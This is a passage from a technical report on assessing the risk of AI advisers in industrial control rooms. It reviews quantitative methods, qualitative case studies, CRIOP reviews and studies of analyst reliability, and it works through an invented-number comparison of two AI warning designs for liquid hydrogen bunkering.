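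Risk OMT can represent bad conditions that make each other worse, which Flehmig and colleagues call non-linearity. When all the conditions in a chosen pair or group of three are worse than average, the model gives them extra weight. Suppose that time pressure at the terminal also deteriorates to an E. If the model treats the scores as certain and leaves out the interaction between training and time pressure, operators miss about 14% of leaks. With an invented weight of 0.5 for that interaction, they miss about 22%.

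*Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic risk assessment* goes further by combining fault trees with models of how an organisation changes over time. It is part of a line of research called SoTeRiA (socio-technical risk analysis), and includes an example intended to show that the combination is feasible and valuable. Such models could in principle represent a company that slowly cuts training because its AI adviser seems to work so well.

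The main weakness of all these models is the numbers that go into them. Zhen and colleagues note that data on the conditions are often limited, so analysts need expert judgement. The choice of formula also matters. With the original scores for the terminal, BORA gives 19% missed leaks. Risk OMT, again with the scores treated as certain, gives 15% if the analyst draws straight lines between the limits and 12% with the curved version that Vatn recommends for wide limits. A few years of records at one terminal would not be enough to show which figure is right.

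For an AI adviser, an analyst could include "transparency of the AI" as a fourth condition, but a score of C means the industry average. There is hardly an industry yet, so experts would have to guess that average as well as the limits.

The models also need a way to represent an adviser that misleads the operator in two tasks. Risk OMT already increases the chance of a second failure after a first one when the tasks are close in time, stress is high or the work is complex. If all else is equal, that chance is nine times as high when the same crew does both tasks as when different crews do them. Risk OMT does not include a shared source of advice among these factors, but an analyst could add it in the same way.

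Flehmig and colleagues recognise that the traditional expression can contain socio-technical conditions, but argue that the conditions then remain latent (hidden inside other quantities) and that analysts may neglect them. The offshore leak frequencies support this argument, because the data reflected human work for years while the calculation varied only with the equipment. A separate variable would at least force someone to ask about training and culture. BORA's table does this too, and places each answer next to the event it affects.

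Adding STA to an analysis that already includes these conditions would count them twice. Suppose an analyst using SPAR-H multiplies the base value of 0.01 by 10 because the adviser's screen is poor, and gets 0.10. If a colleague then sets STA at 1.5 because the same screen makes the adviser hard to understand, the result rises to 0.15. To avoid this, the first analyst would have to leave the interface, training and work processes at their neutral values, and would lose the information about which task each one affects.

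Historical frequencies cause a similar problem because they already reflect the faults of the plants they come from. BORA allows for this by giving average conditions a multiplier of 1, but STA is 1 when alignment is sufficient, which is not the same as average. If most plants in the records had poor training, their leak frequencies already include its effects, and an STA above 1 for another plant with equally poor training would count those effects twice.

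### Stating how much is known

The two approaches described so far produce a number even when hardly anyone knows what it should be. Since 2015, Norway's petroleum regulations have addressed this by making clear that risk means the consequences of an activity with associated uncertainty. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, explain that Havtil wanted to correct a narrow focus on probabilities and consequences. That focus works reasonably well for stable, familiar processes, where past incidents are a good guide to future ones.

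The risk researcher Terje Aven had proposed a similar definition in 2012. As Ringstad and colleagues summarise it, a description of risk consists of specified consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them, and the knowledge on which both rest. A probability can still serve as the measure of uncertainty, but the analyst also has to judge the strength of knowledge, meaning how good the evidence behind the estimate is. For example, two plants may both expect operators to miss 10% of leaks, one based on 20 years of records and the other on a supplier's claim. A manager should treat the two estimates differently, even though the plants' triplets are identical.

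Lootz and colleagues argue that knowledge about AI in the petroleum industry is weak. Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents by 2025 and had found no systematic reporting within companies. Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of an AI incident anywhere in the industry. The lack of reports could mean that the systems are safe, or that nobody recognises the AI's role when something goes wrong.

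Good test results may not stay valid for long. Lootz and colleagues report that suppliers did not always tell buyers about updates, and that it was sometimes unclear who would maintain the system. They also found that project teams usually assessed one person working with one AI system. Real control rooms have several people and many systems, but this complexity hardly featured in the risk assessments the researchers had seen. Developers disagreed about whether language models that answer from company documents belong in high-risk work.

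These observations come from Havtil's audits, meetings and commissioned studies since 2018. Lootz and colleagues do not count how many projects had each problem, and they also met developers who knew the hazards well. They report that discussing uncertainty has been particularly valuable with developers new to the industry. This is the regulator's own impression and does not establish that companies chose safer designs as a result.

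For the imaginary alarm adviser, an assessor might set out the knowledge behind each figure like this:

| Figure | Evidence | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fail 5% of the time without AI | Years of simulator sessions at the plant | Strong |
| The adviser is right 95% of the time | Supplier's test on recorded alarm floods, few of them dangerous | Weak for dangerous floods |
| Operators fail 2% of the time after right advice | Trial with 20 operators, many right diagnoses each | Moderate |
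| Operators fail 40% of the time after wrong advice | Same trial, one wrong diagnosis each | Weak |

At face value, these figures favour the adviser, with a failure rate of 3.9% against 5% without AI. But the trial was so small that the overall rate with the adviser could be as low as 2.9% or as high as 5.1%, which would be slightly worse than having no AI. Even this range assumes that the adviser is right 95% of the time in dangerous floods, which the supplier has hardly tested. The company can use the table to decide what to find out next.

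Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from studying more general AI systems in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want analysts to report uncertainty explicitly, and they treat a model's test scores as inputs to a risk estimate rather than as the estimate itself. Where data are missing, they recommend questioning experts in a structured way and calibrating their judgements, which normally means checking how well those judgements match known answers.

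Zhen and colleagues handle weak knowledge inside the calculation. Their experts may give a range instead of a single score, or no score at all. The method then combines the answers, giving more weight to experts who are older, hold a higher position, have served longer and have more education. Experts over 60 get the highest score for age and those under 30 the lowest. Seniority may be a fair guide to who understands maintenance on a platform, but it is a doubtful guide to who understands a type of AI that nobody had used five years ago. The final result is also a single number, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts were confident.

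A judgement about the strength of knowledge is subjective, so two assessors may disagree about what counts as "weak", and it doesn't show how much to spend on reducing the risk. But it does keep ignorance separate from bad conditions, which a multiplier cannot do. An assessor who knows nothing about a plant's safety culture has no good value to enter for the organisational part of STA, because 1 would treat the culture as sufficient and 2 would treat it as the worst possible. Neither value would record that someone needs to visit the plant to find out.

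## Comparing designs by qualitative case study, and how reliable the results are

A company choosing between two versions of an AI adviser rarely has failure statistics for either, because few such systems are in service and serious accidents are rare with or without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten plants use a version with a true rate of one accident per plant every 500 years, and ten use a version with a rate of one every 1,000 years. After ten years, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 20 plants has had an accident, even though one version is twice as dangerous as the other.

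The company also has to choose early, because changes become more expensive as a project goes on. For example, moving an alarm list costs less on a drawing than on a screen that five crews have learned to use. *CRIOP*, a handbook for reviewing control rooms (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), gives round, illustrative figures of $10 to $100 for a change in the analysis phase and $10,000 to $100,000 for the same change once the control room is in operation.

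Assessors therefore often compare designs qualitatively. They work out whether each difference between the designs is likely to improve or worsen the operators' performance, and why, without estimating by how much. An in-depth comparison of this kind for one plant is a case study.

### Tracing the differences between two designs

The assessor first needs a case in which the effect in question could occur. Flehmig and colleagues chose hydrogen refuelling for their comparison because its people, technology and organisation depend closely on one another, and because it offered a single system with two distinct designs. Choosing a case this way makes an effect easier to find, so finding it is weak evidence that the effect is common. An assessor who wants to convince sceptics could instead choose a plant where the effect seems unlikely. If an experienced crew with half an hour to spare still follows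 a wrong diagnosis, a tired crew with five minutes probably will too.

The plant and the hazard must stay the same when comparing designs. In the imaginary reactor from earlier, the cooling water fails during an alarm flood and the operator has ten minutes to close the catalyst feed. In design A, the adviser names one likely cause. In design B, it also shows the readings that support or contradict that cause. The crew, procedures and emergency shutdown are the same in both. If the assessor also gave design B a better-trained crew, nobody could tell whether the screen or the training had helped.

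Next, the assessor lists everything that differs, including side effects. The extra readings in design B take up space, so the main screen shows six alarms instead of eight. They also take time to read. The assessor then follows each difference through the same scenarios, in this case a right diagnosis, a wrong one and an adviser that has stopped working. The results, again invented, might look like this:

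| Difference in design B | Scenario | Effect on the operator's response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling flow appears next to the diagnosis | Adviser wrongly blames a sensor | Better | Three of four operators noticed the low flow when they talked through the scenario |
| Room for six alarms instead of eight | Adviser wrongly blames a sensor | Worse | A useful pressure alarm ranked seventh in a recorded flood |
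| More to read before acting | Adviser is right | Worse | Operators took about 20 seconds longer in a timed walk-through |
| More readings on the screen | Adviser has stopped working | Unclear | The supplier has not decided whether the readings stay visible |

Flehmig and colleagues record such directions as arrows on the branches of an event tree. A design that is at least as good as the other in every scenario is the better choice whatever the exact numbers are, provided the list of scenarios is complete. Here the directions conflict. Suppose design B lowers the chance of failure after wrong advice from 40% to 30%, but the extra reading raises the chance of failure after right advice from 2% to 3%. Design B is then safer only if the adviser is wrong more than one time in eleven. The company cannot choose between these two designs from a qualitative comparison alone, but it can use the comparison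 to identify which two changes it needs to measure.

Before concluding that a design caused an effect, the assessor looks for other explanations. The three operators may have noticed the low cooling flow because they had worked through the same failure with design A an hour earlier, or because the person leading the exercise had helped to develop design B and gave them a hint. The assessor can address the first possibility by having half the operators start with design B, and the second by having someone neutral lead the exercise.

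### Where the evidence comes from

Documents such as alarm rules, procedures and the supplier's test reports are easy to collect and exist before the control room does. They describe how the company intends people to work, while interviews can reveal what people do instead, for instance that every shift silences the same alarm without looking at it. However, operators who fear blame may just repeat the procedure. Operators may also be honestly mistaken about what they would do, as the pilots in Stein's account were.

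In a task walk-through, an operator goes through a task step by step at the screens or a mock-up, while the assessor notes what information each step needs and how long it takes. This is a good way to find problems such as an important reading being two display pages away. But the operator knows what is coming and has nothing else to attend to, so the task will usually take longer in a real disturbance.

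In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through an imagined accident using drawings and screen prints. This can bring out misunderstandings between people who seldom meet. For example, the operator may expect maintenance staff to report a bypassed trip, while the maintenance staff expect the operator to see it on the screen. The method is poorly suited to studying over-reliance, because participants know that something is about to go wrong, and operators who are waiting for the AI to make a mistake are not relying on it.

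### CRIOP, a review with the operators in the room

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a method for combining such evidence to check whether a control room lets operators work safely and efficiently in every kind of operation, from start-up to emergencies. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF maintains it. The first version appeared in 1990, after a project supported by three oil companies, and a Norwegian offshore standard recommended it in 1997.

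The leader of the review group knows human factors and is preferably a neutral outsider. The group also includes a note-taker, two or ideally three control room operators, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and a human factors specialist from the project. At least one operator should have long experience. Before the workshop, the members receive documents such as the alarm strategy, screen prints and task analyses, and someone assesses the operators' workload. The workshop takes two to five days, and the whole review, with preparation and report, usually takes 10 to 30 working days.

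The group starts with checklists. Johnsen and colleagues give the following numbers of questions and suggested times:

| Checklist | Questions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| General | 37 | 4 |
| Control and safety systems | 71 | 6 |
| Job organisation | 21 | 2 |
| Layout | 29 | 3 |
| Working environment | 32 | 3 |
| Procedures | 19 | 2 |
| Training and competence | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 236 | 22 |

The group has less than six minutes per question, so it has to prepare answers in advance and concentrate on the problems. Johnsen and colleagues expect each project to select the questions that matter to it, and they suggest ten for a quick check. "Yes" is always the desirable answer, and the group has to explain every "no" and "not applicable". But "yes" can mean that the project has planned something but not yet done it. Two designs could therefore have the same number of yeses even if operators have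 thoroughly tested one and the other's tests are only scheduled.

The second part, scenario analysis, covers how operators would handle particular events. The group picks two to four scenarios in which several barriers fail, the operators are under stress and the outcome depends on what they do. The scenarios need not be probable, but everyone has to accept that they are possible. Accidents elsewhere are a good source if the group adapts them. In one example, after a poor handover between shifts, an operator switches to another condensate pump during maintenance on a safety valve, and a leak follows. If an installation has no condensate pumps, the group can change the equipment in the scenario to an oil pump and a manual valve, and keep the poor handover.

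The group then draws the scenario on a large sheet of paper. Each person or piece of equipment that acts has its own row, and time runs from left to right. The group writes each event on a sticky note and draws arrows from causes to effects. For each arrow, the group asks whether the first event was enough to cause the second and, if not, what else was necessary.

For every event that involves a control room operator, the group asks questions about the operator's situation awareness, such as whether another source of information could contradict the main one, whether any procedure defines which source to trust, and how the operator judges reliability. These questions suit an AI adviser well. In design A of the imaginary reactor, the cooling flow contradicts the diagnosis but is shown on another page, and no procedure tells the operator which to believe. The group would record both as weak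 points.

CRIOP reviews a single design, but a group can use it to compare two by keeping the same diagram and changing only the events that the new design affects. Design B puts the cooling flow on the main screen, which removes the first weak point but not the second.

At the end, participants vote on which findings matter most. In the handbook's sample results, operators' legs touching the underside of the desk gets 20 votes, while a failure to suppress unnecessary alarms gets 10. The vote is understandable because operators sit at that desk every day, but it measures what the group cares about, not the risk of a major accident. SINTEF's online guide, *The CRIOP methodology step by step*, notes that findings tend to be negative and that a weak point does not always require a design change, since the purpose is often to make operators aware of a possible problem. Raising awareness is a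 weak remedy by the 2025 handbook's own ranking, which puts removing a hazard or redesigning equipment above changing how people work.

The 2025 edition adds questions about automation and AI, including whether operators can understand what an AI system is doing and why, can easily take over from it, and have enough time and information to act before an incident. An appendix contains 50 questions by the human factors specialist Barry Kirwan, who drew mainly on aviation. SINTEF (2025) presents the appendix as optional support. Kirwan calls the guidance preliminary, suggests reviewing it within one or two years, and advises against using language models for safety-critical tasks.

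A review group can answer some of the 50 questions from drawings and training plans, such as whether at least one display shows the state of the plant unfiltered by the AI, whether operators practise recognising strange output, and whether they sometimes work with the AI switched off. Other questions need a proper trial, such as whether the team makes fewer errors with the AI, or whether the AI handles rare cases. If the group answers these from the supplier's assurances, the report will record a "yes" for questions that are still open.

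Most published uses of CRIOP for automation are demonstrations. For example, *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a trial of an adapted scenario analysis on a prototype screen for supervising a self-driving ferry from shore. Such a trial can show that a group can do the analysis, but checking whether the group finds the right problems would require comparing its findings with what later goes wrong.

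### Four tests of a case study

Robert Yin, an American social scientist who wrote a standard textbook on case studies, proposes four tests of their quality.

A study has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. A company comparing over-reliance under two designs should count how often operators follow the adviser when it is wrong. If the adviser is usually right, counting every time they follow it would mostly count good decisions. Yin recommends using several sources of evidence, so the assessor could also ask the operators what they checked before acting.

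Internal validity concerns cause and effect. Suppose a crew using design B closes the catalyst feed sooner than a crew using design A. If the faster crew had emergency training the week before, the assessor cannot conclude that the design made the difference. The assessor therefore looks for rival explanations.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds elsewhere. A result from a reactor with two operators and ten minutes to act may not apply to a fuel terminal with one operator and two minutes. Yin argues that researchers should generalise from a case to a theory, not to a population as they would from a survey. The theory here might be that operators reject wrong advice more often when a contradicting reading is in view. A second case can then test it under different conditions. University of Queensland's project *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in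 mining*, for example, used three cases to assess four ways of finding hazards, including STPA and failure mode analysis, which goes through the ways each component can fail. In these cases, people worked around self-driving haulage vehicles, ran an automated longwall mine and controlled processing plants remotely.

A case study is reliable if another assessor who followed the same procedure in the same case would reach the same findings. After reading the same interview with an operator who ignored a diagnosis, one assessor might record "did not trust the adviser" and another "had no time to read it". The first finding would lead designers to improve the explanations, and the second would lead them to shorten the message. Yin recommends a written protocol and an organised record of the evidence, so that others can see how the assessor got from an interview to a conclusion.

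A case study that meets these tests can show how one thing leads to another, or provide a counterexample. If a supplier claims that an extra monitor always makes a system safer, one well-documented plant where the monitor confused the crew refutes the claim. A case worked out only on paper is weaker, because it shows only that such confusion is plausible. Flehmig and colleagues accept that their own case shows that their variable may be relevant but does not formally validate it.

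A single case cannot show how often something happens. If three out of four operators overlook an alarm in a CRIOP scenario, this does not mean that operators overlook it 75% of the time, since the group deliberately chose a difficult scenario. The comparison of STPA with HAZOP at the fertiliser plant has the same limit.

### Whether analysts agree

Researchers have tested reliability by giving several people the same analysis. The most detailed results come from methods for explaining past accidents, which are similar to the methods for predicting new ones. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people in Queensland who worked in safety or human factors analysed the death of a pedestrian hit by an automated Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. They repeated the analysis four weeks later.

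Each participant used three methods. AcciMap arranges causes by level, from government down to equipment, and links them. STAMP-CAST, Leveson's method for analysing past accidents, uses the same kind of control structure as STPA. AcciNet, which is newer, attaches causes to a network of tasks. The researchers supplied the list of causes, so participants only had to place each cause in the system and link or classify it.

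The main measure was a correlation between two analyses:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of options that both analyses include, b the number that only the first includes, c the number that only the second includes, and d the number that neither includes. The result is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two analysts who each tick ten hazards on a list of 50 score 0 if they share two hazards, 0.5 if they share six and 0.75 if they share eight. The researchers regarded 0.8 as a strong correlation and 0.5 as a moderate one.

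| Method | Same person after four weeks | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The first column gives averages for all 30 participants. The second gives medians for ten experienced participants, whom the researchers compared with one another in the second session. STAMP-CAST did significantly better than the other two methods in that comparison, but no method came near 0.8. The links in AcciMap were the least stable part. Participants had drawn only 36% of their second-session links in the first session.

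Most participants had little or no experience with the three methods. They had about half an hour of practice on each and one hour for each analysis, so trained specialists with more time might agree more. However, participants received the causes and, for STAMP-CAST, a finished control structure. Analysts at a plant have to produce these themselves, so they have more to disagree about.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated STPA and two other methods that treat the workplace as a system. It measured how well analysts' results agreed with their own earlier results and with an expert standard. Agreement was weak to moderate on both measures for all three methods, with no significant differences between them. STPA produced the longest list of risks, which is an advantage only if the additional risks are real. *Are accident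 analysis methods fit for purpose?*, also by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared results from the three accident methods with an expert analysis and again found unsatisfactory agreement.

These results show that a company should not assume that one person's list of hazards is complete, or that any competent person would have produced the same list. They do not show that systematic analysis is useless, because the experiments did not compare the methods with using no method, and even the weakest scores were better than chance.

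### Using teams and repeating the analysis

Defenders of these methods reply that analysts in industry seldom work alone. Dallat, Salmon and Goode give this reply some support in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. They tested Net-HARMS, one of the methods in the 2022 study, against an expert analysis used as the standard. Individuals did poorly, but the pooled results of a whole group did much better. They also asked experts to look at the "false alarms", the risks that participants had named but the standard did not include, and some of these may have been credible. The standard was itself an analysis, written by Dallat and Salmon and reviewed by other experts, so gaps in it may explain part of the poor agreement.

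Pooling has a cost, since it collects people's mistakes along with their insights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list contains 20 real hazards and 80 spurious ones, and that each analyst independently picks half of the real ones and a tenth of the spurious ones. On average, five analysts would then produce:

| Hazards kept | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Those named by one particular analyst | 10 | 8 |
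| Those named by any of the five | 19 | 33 |
| Those named by at least two of the five | 16 | 7 |

A list of the hazards that at least two people name is better on both counts than one analyst's list. In practice the gain would be smaller, because colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The rule would also discard a hazard that only the maintenance technician knows about. It makes more sense to use the number of people who named each hazard to decide what to examine first, and to ask the technician before deleting anything.

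When a team discusses the analysis from the start, one confident member can persuade the rest, which can't happen when five people work separately. Teams also differ from one another. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises a healthcare study in which three independent teams used AcciMap and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. A company can get some of the benefits of both separate work and discussion by letting people write their own lists before the group meets.

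Another reply is that assessors should combine several methods. This is worth doing because failure mode analysis starts from components, STPA from control actions and a CRIOP scenario from a sequence of events, so a hazard that one of them misses may turn up in another. But if the same team carries out all of them, similar results are not independent confirmation, because the team brings the same assumptions about the plant to each method.

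The low agreement between repeated analyses matters especially when a company compares designs. If an analyst studies design A in March and design B in April, much of the difference between the two lists of hazards may come from the analyst. Studying both designs in the same session reduces this problem. The company can also ask the analyst to study design A again without looking at the first list. If the two lists for design A differ as much as the lists for A and B, the comparison has not yet found a difference between the designs.

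## Worked comparison on paper: an AI warning system for hydrogen bunkering

Flehmig and colleagues applied their idea of socio-technical alignment to two designs for one warning system, used when bunkering (fuelling) ships with liquid hydrogen. Leaked liquid hydrogen turns into an invisible, odourless gas that burns in air at concentrations from 4%, called the lower flammable limit, to 75%. A control room operator oversees the transfer, and an emergency shutdown stops it automatically if the gas reaches the lower limit.

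The AI predicts whether the gas will exceed the limit within 200 seconds. A warning gives the operator time to try less drastic measures than a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. In later work, the same researchers mention slowing the transfer, turning on ventilation and starting water sprinklers. If these measures succeed, the ship gets its fuel without anyone relying on the shutdown.

Flehmig and colleagues wanted a case in which people and technology depend closely on one another and which allowed them to compare two designs. People and organisation matter in hydrogen safety. Hammer, Leisner and colleagues (2025) reviewed a database of 575 hydrogen accidents for *Study investigating the safety of hydrogen as fuel on ships*, a report by the ship classification company DNV for the European Maritime Safety Agency. They found that nearly half the accidents involved human and organisational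 errors, and that guidance for the shore side of bunkering was missing. The International Maritime Organization approved interim guidelines for hydrogen-fuelled ships in May 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, but these cover the ship, so a company writing procedures for a control room on shore has less guidance to build on.

### Two designs and one event tree

The basic design, which Flehmig and colleagues call "naive", has no safeguards around the AI except a voting component that combines its outputs. The safeguarded design adds an input guard and an AI monitor. Before the AI uses the data, the guard checks them for problems such as missing values or a sensor reading that never changes. The monitor checks for data unlike the AI's training data and for unusual behaviour inside the model. It reports to the operator, who can overrule the AI. The emergency shutdown is the same in both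 designs.

The event tree begins when leaked hydrogen starts to disperse. What happens next depends on the AI, the operator and the shutdown:

- If the AI warns and the operator acts correctly, the transfer can be completed.
- If the AI warns but the operator does not act correctly, the shutdown has to stop the transfer. If it fails, there is an accident.
- If the AI gives no warning, everything depends on the shutdown.

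The last branch excludes the possibility that an operator notices the rising gas readings without the AI's help. This assumption is pessimistic, but it applies to both designs.

Flehmig and colleagues then read the tree in two ways. In the traditional reading, the guard and monitor make the AI miss fewer dangerous dispersions. There are fewer accidents and shutdowns, more transfers are completed, and the risk falls.

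This reading also has fewer accidents on the branch where the AI warns and the operator fails. Better warnings alone cannot achieve that, because if the AI warns more often and operators respond as before, they mishandle more warnings. The supposedly technical reading therefore also assumes that people respond better with the new components than without them.

The socio-technical reading allows for the opposite. If nobody explains the monitor properly, operators will not know what its messages mean. Their task becomes harder because they have to judge both a forecast and a comment on it. The AI's forecast, the monitor's message and the operator's own experience may also conflict, so the company needs new procedures and training to settle which to trust. Flehmig and colleagues conclude that the added components may raise or lower the risk, and that only a deeper assessment can determine which.

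They did not make that assessment or calculate an STA value for either design, and they write that the case is not sufficient for formal validation. The two readings differ mainly in the direction of one arrow, the operator's response to a warning, and the case contains no evidence for either direction.

### The same tree with numbers

Invented numbers can show how much depends on it. Every branch of an event tree depends on the one before, as Johnsrud, Skaret-Thoresen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability and safety analysis*, an earlier part of the DNV study, explain. The chance of a correct action is therefore the chance after a warning, and the shutdown's chance of failure applies when it has to act. The probability that a dispersion ends in an accident is

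P = (1 − w × a) × s

where w is the chance that the AI warns, a the chance that the operator then acts correctly, and s the chance that the shutdown fails. Take s as 0.01 in both designs:

| | Basic | Safeguarded, same response | Safeguarded, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warns (w) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Operator acts correctly (a) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Transfer completed | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.679 |
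| Shutdown stops the transfer | 0.277 | 0.222 | 0.318 |
| Accident | 0.0028 | 0.00224 | 0.00321 |

If operators respond as before, the guard and monitor prevent one accident in five. If the share of correct actions falls from 80% to 70%, accidents become about 15% more frequent than in the basic design, although the AI now misses far fewer dispersions.

The two designs perform equally well when w × a is the same for both, which happens at a = 0.72/0.97, or about 0.74. The shutdown's failure rate does not affect this figure as long as it is the same for both designs, but the AI's initial warning rate does. If the AI already gave a warning 97% of the time and the new components raised this to 99%, a fall in correct actions from 80% to just over 78% would cancel the benefit. The better the AI is to begin with, the less extra difficulty for the operator a safeguard can justify.

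An ordinary event tree thus captures the effect that worries Flehmig and colleagues, as long as the analyst re-estimates the operator's response for the new design. The traditional reading goes wrong only if the analyst changes w but not a.

The STA variable adds nothing to this calculation, because an analyst has to estimate the operator's response to find its value. The worse response makes an accident about 1.43 times as likely (0.00321/0.00224), so STA could be set at 1.43. Applying that multiplier after lowering a to 0.70 gives an accident probability of 0.0046, which counts the same effect twice. Applying it to the figures with the old response gives the right accident probability, but raises the probability of completing the transfer to 0.776 × 1.43 = 1.11, which is impossible.

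That estimate is hard to get, because a company would need about 770 independent operator responses for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller trial could still detect a large fall, or show why operators misread the monitor.

### What the tree leaves out

The tree begins with a dispersion, so it leaves out false warnings, which occur when nothing has leaked. A guard or monitor that produced many of them would look harmless in the analysis. Johnsrud and colleagues also leave out unnecessary shutdowns, because their subject is major accidents. This omission is more serious for a system that warns people, since operators who have interrupted several transfers for nothing may hesitate during a real leak. An analyst could draw a second tree that starts with a normal transfer and a false warning, and take the frequency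 of false warnings into account when estimating a.

Some leaks also ignite before anyone can respond. In a set of 81 hydrogen incidents that Johnsrud and colleagues cite, only four had a reported delay between release and ignition. They mention that some experts think immediate ignition is less common than this suggests, and that in experiments, hydrogen released at more than a kilogram per second did not ignite spontaneously. Still, their event tree for hydrogen ships has immediate ignition as its first branch.

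Large leaks leave little time even if they do not ignite at once. At 0.1 kilograms per second, a cloud big enough to do serious damage can form in about five seconds. Johnsrud and colleagues therefore give no credit for the crew's response in their analysis of compressed hydrogen stored on deck. They also assume that the automatic shutdown comes too late for leaks of this size or larger. This sets a to 0 and s to 1 in the formula, so every such dispersion counts as an accident in both designs.

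A slow leak gives the AI a better chance to help, but its warning may come less than 200 seconds before the shutdown. In the bunkering case, the shutdown acts at the flammable limit. For certain enclosed spaces on gas-fuelled ships, Johnsrud and colleagues describe an alarm when one detector reads 20% of that limit and a shutdown when two detectors read 40%. If the gas concentration rose steadily and took 200 seconds to reach the limit, the alarm would sound after 40 seconds and the shutdown would act after 80. An AI that warned the moment the leak began would be only 40 seconds ahead of a simple alarm. The comparison doesn't include a third design with such an alarm and no AI, which an operating company would want to see before buying either of the other two.

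Finally, the tree assumes that a correct action works, but an operator could heed the warning, turn on the fans at once and still have an explosive room. Johnsrud and colleagues describe a simulation of a gas leak in a ventilated room the size of a small shipping container. Even at ten times the original ventilation rate, gas filled the room within seconds. Going from five to ten times the original rate reduced the flammable cloud only from about 15 to 13 cubic metres, although the strongest ventilation cleared the gas in about half the time the original rate needed.

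### A newer prediction system

The 200-second model in the bunkering case comes from *Towards Accident Prevention on Liquid Hydrogen* by Alfarizi, Ustolin and colleagues (2023). They used random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and data from large leak tests in a closed room and outdoors. They report accurate predictions under different test conditions.

Aaneby, Gjesdal and Voie (2021), in *Large scale leakage of liquid hydrogen (LH2)*, describe tests of this kind by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In the closed room, hydrogen replaced almost all the air within 30 seconds. Even if a model correctly predicted that such a room would be above the limit in 200 seconds, the operator would have had less than half a minute to prevent it. Outdoors, flammable gas reached 50 metres from the leak, but it stayed in a narrow plume that followed the wind, so a few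 badly placed sensors might detect nothing.

In 2026, Flehmig and colleagues themselves expressed doubts about the 200-second model. They call its accuracy promising but question whether it would hold for leaks unlike those in the tests. The model learned from individual readings, and readings taken moments apart in one leak are closely related. If some end up in the training data and others in the test data, a model can score well without being able to handle a new leak. Flehmig and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no answer is enough for a simple alarm but doesn't show an operator how the gas will spread.

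Their own system forecasts how compressed, rather than liquid, hydrogen spreads in confined spaces such as the room around a ship's tank connections. When any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks begin to estimate how fast the gas is leaking. They use the readings of 29 sensors and 15 measures derived from them, such as how quickly the highest reading is rising. After ten seconds, the system averages the networks' estimates and keeps that figure for the rest of the leak. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then uses this leak rate to forecast the concentration at any point in the room, including points without a sensor, and gives a range of uncertainty for each forecast.

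The data came from 22 experiments and ten computer simulations of hydrogen leaking into a channel 5.8 metres long. Six simulations reproduced experiments, so there were only 26 different leaks. The largest released 1.27 grams per second, about one eightieth of the rate that can form a dangerous cloud in five seconds. Flehmig and colleagues kept all the readings from a leak together in either the training or the test data, which avoids the problem they saw in the earlier work.

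The first stage's estimates of the leak rate were off by 0.052 grams per second on average, or about 15% of the average leak rate in the data. The second stage's average error was 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen. This is the figure in their summary, but they obtained it by giving the model the true leak rate, which nobody knows during a real leak. When they used the first stage's estimate instead, the error rose to 0.0249, or about 2.5 percentage points.

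Flehmig and colleagues consider the increase acceptable and compare the error with the sensors' accuracy of one percentage point. For an operator, the flammable limit of 4% is a more useful comparison. With an error of 2.5 points, a forecast of 3% could mean an actual concentration of 5.5%, which is flammable. The test readings averaged about 10%, so errors may be smaller near the limit, but Flehmig and colleagues give no separate figure for that range.

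The model's uncertainty ranges are wider than they should be. Those meant to contain 95% of the measurements contained 99%, and those meant to contain half contained 88%. This is better than ranges that are too narrow, which an alternative version of the model often gave for large leaks. But the 95% ranges were on average almost 13 percentage points wide, more than three times the flammable limit. Such a range can easily include both harmless and explosive concentrations, and an operator who sees one at every leak may learn to ignore them. These figures describe only the second stage, not the two stages together.

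The system's worst errors occur with the most dangerous leaks. The first stage severely underestimated leaks above one gram per second because the data contained few of them, so the second stage forecasts too little gas. Flehmig and colleagues recognise this as a critical safety concern and call their results a proof of concept. They have not yet built the input guard and AI monitor meant to catch such cases.

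They report no test with operators either, although the system is meant to improve operators' situation awareness. The results therefore give some evidence about w for small leaks in a channel, but none about a. They recommend involving operators in development from the start, or at least training them to interpret the uncertainty. Every test contained a leak, so the question of false warnings also remains open. The forecast starts at a reading of 0.9%, which is slightly less than the sensors' possible error, so a sensor within its specification could trigger a forecast in clean air.

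### Whether a faulty safeguard can do harm

Flehmig and colleagues write in 2026 that faults in the guard or monitor may cause unnecessary action but do not compromise the system's safety, because the shutdown is independent of them. In 2025, the same three researchers had argued that adding these two components could increase the risk of the whole system even when both work properly.

The later claim is correct if "safety" means that the shutdown still works when it has to, but wrong if it means the chance of an accident. Suppose the guard mistakenly rejects good data in one out of ten dispersions that the AI would have predicted. In the numerical example, w then falls from 0.97 to 0.873. The shutdown is as reliable as before, but it has to act more often. With operators acting correctly 80% of the time, the probability of an accident is 0.0030, compared with 0.0028 in the basic design,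 which has no guard.

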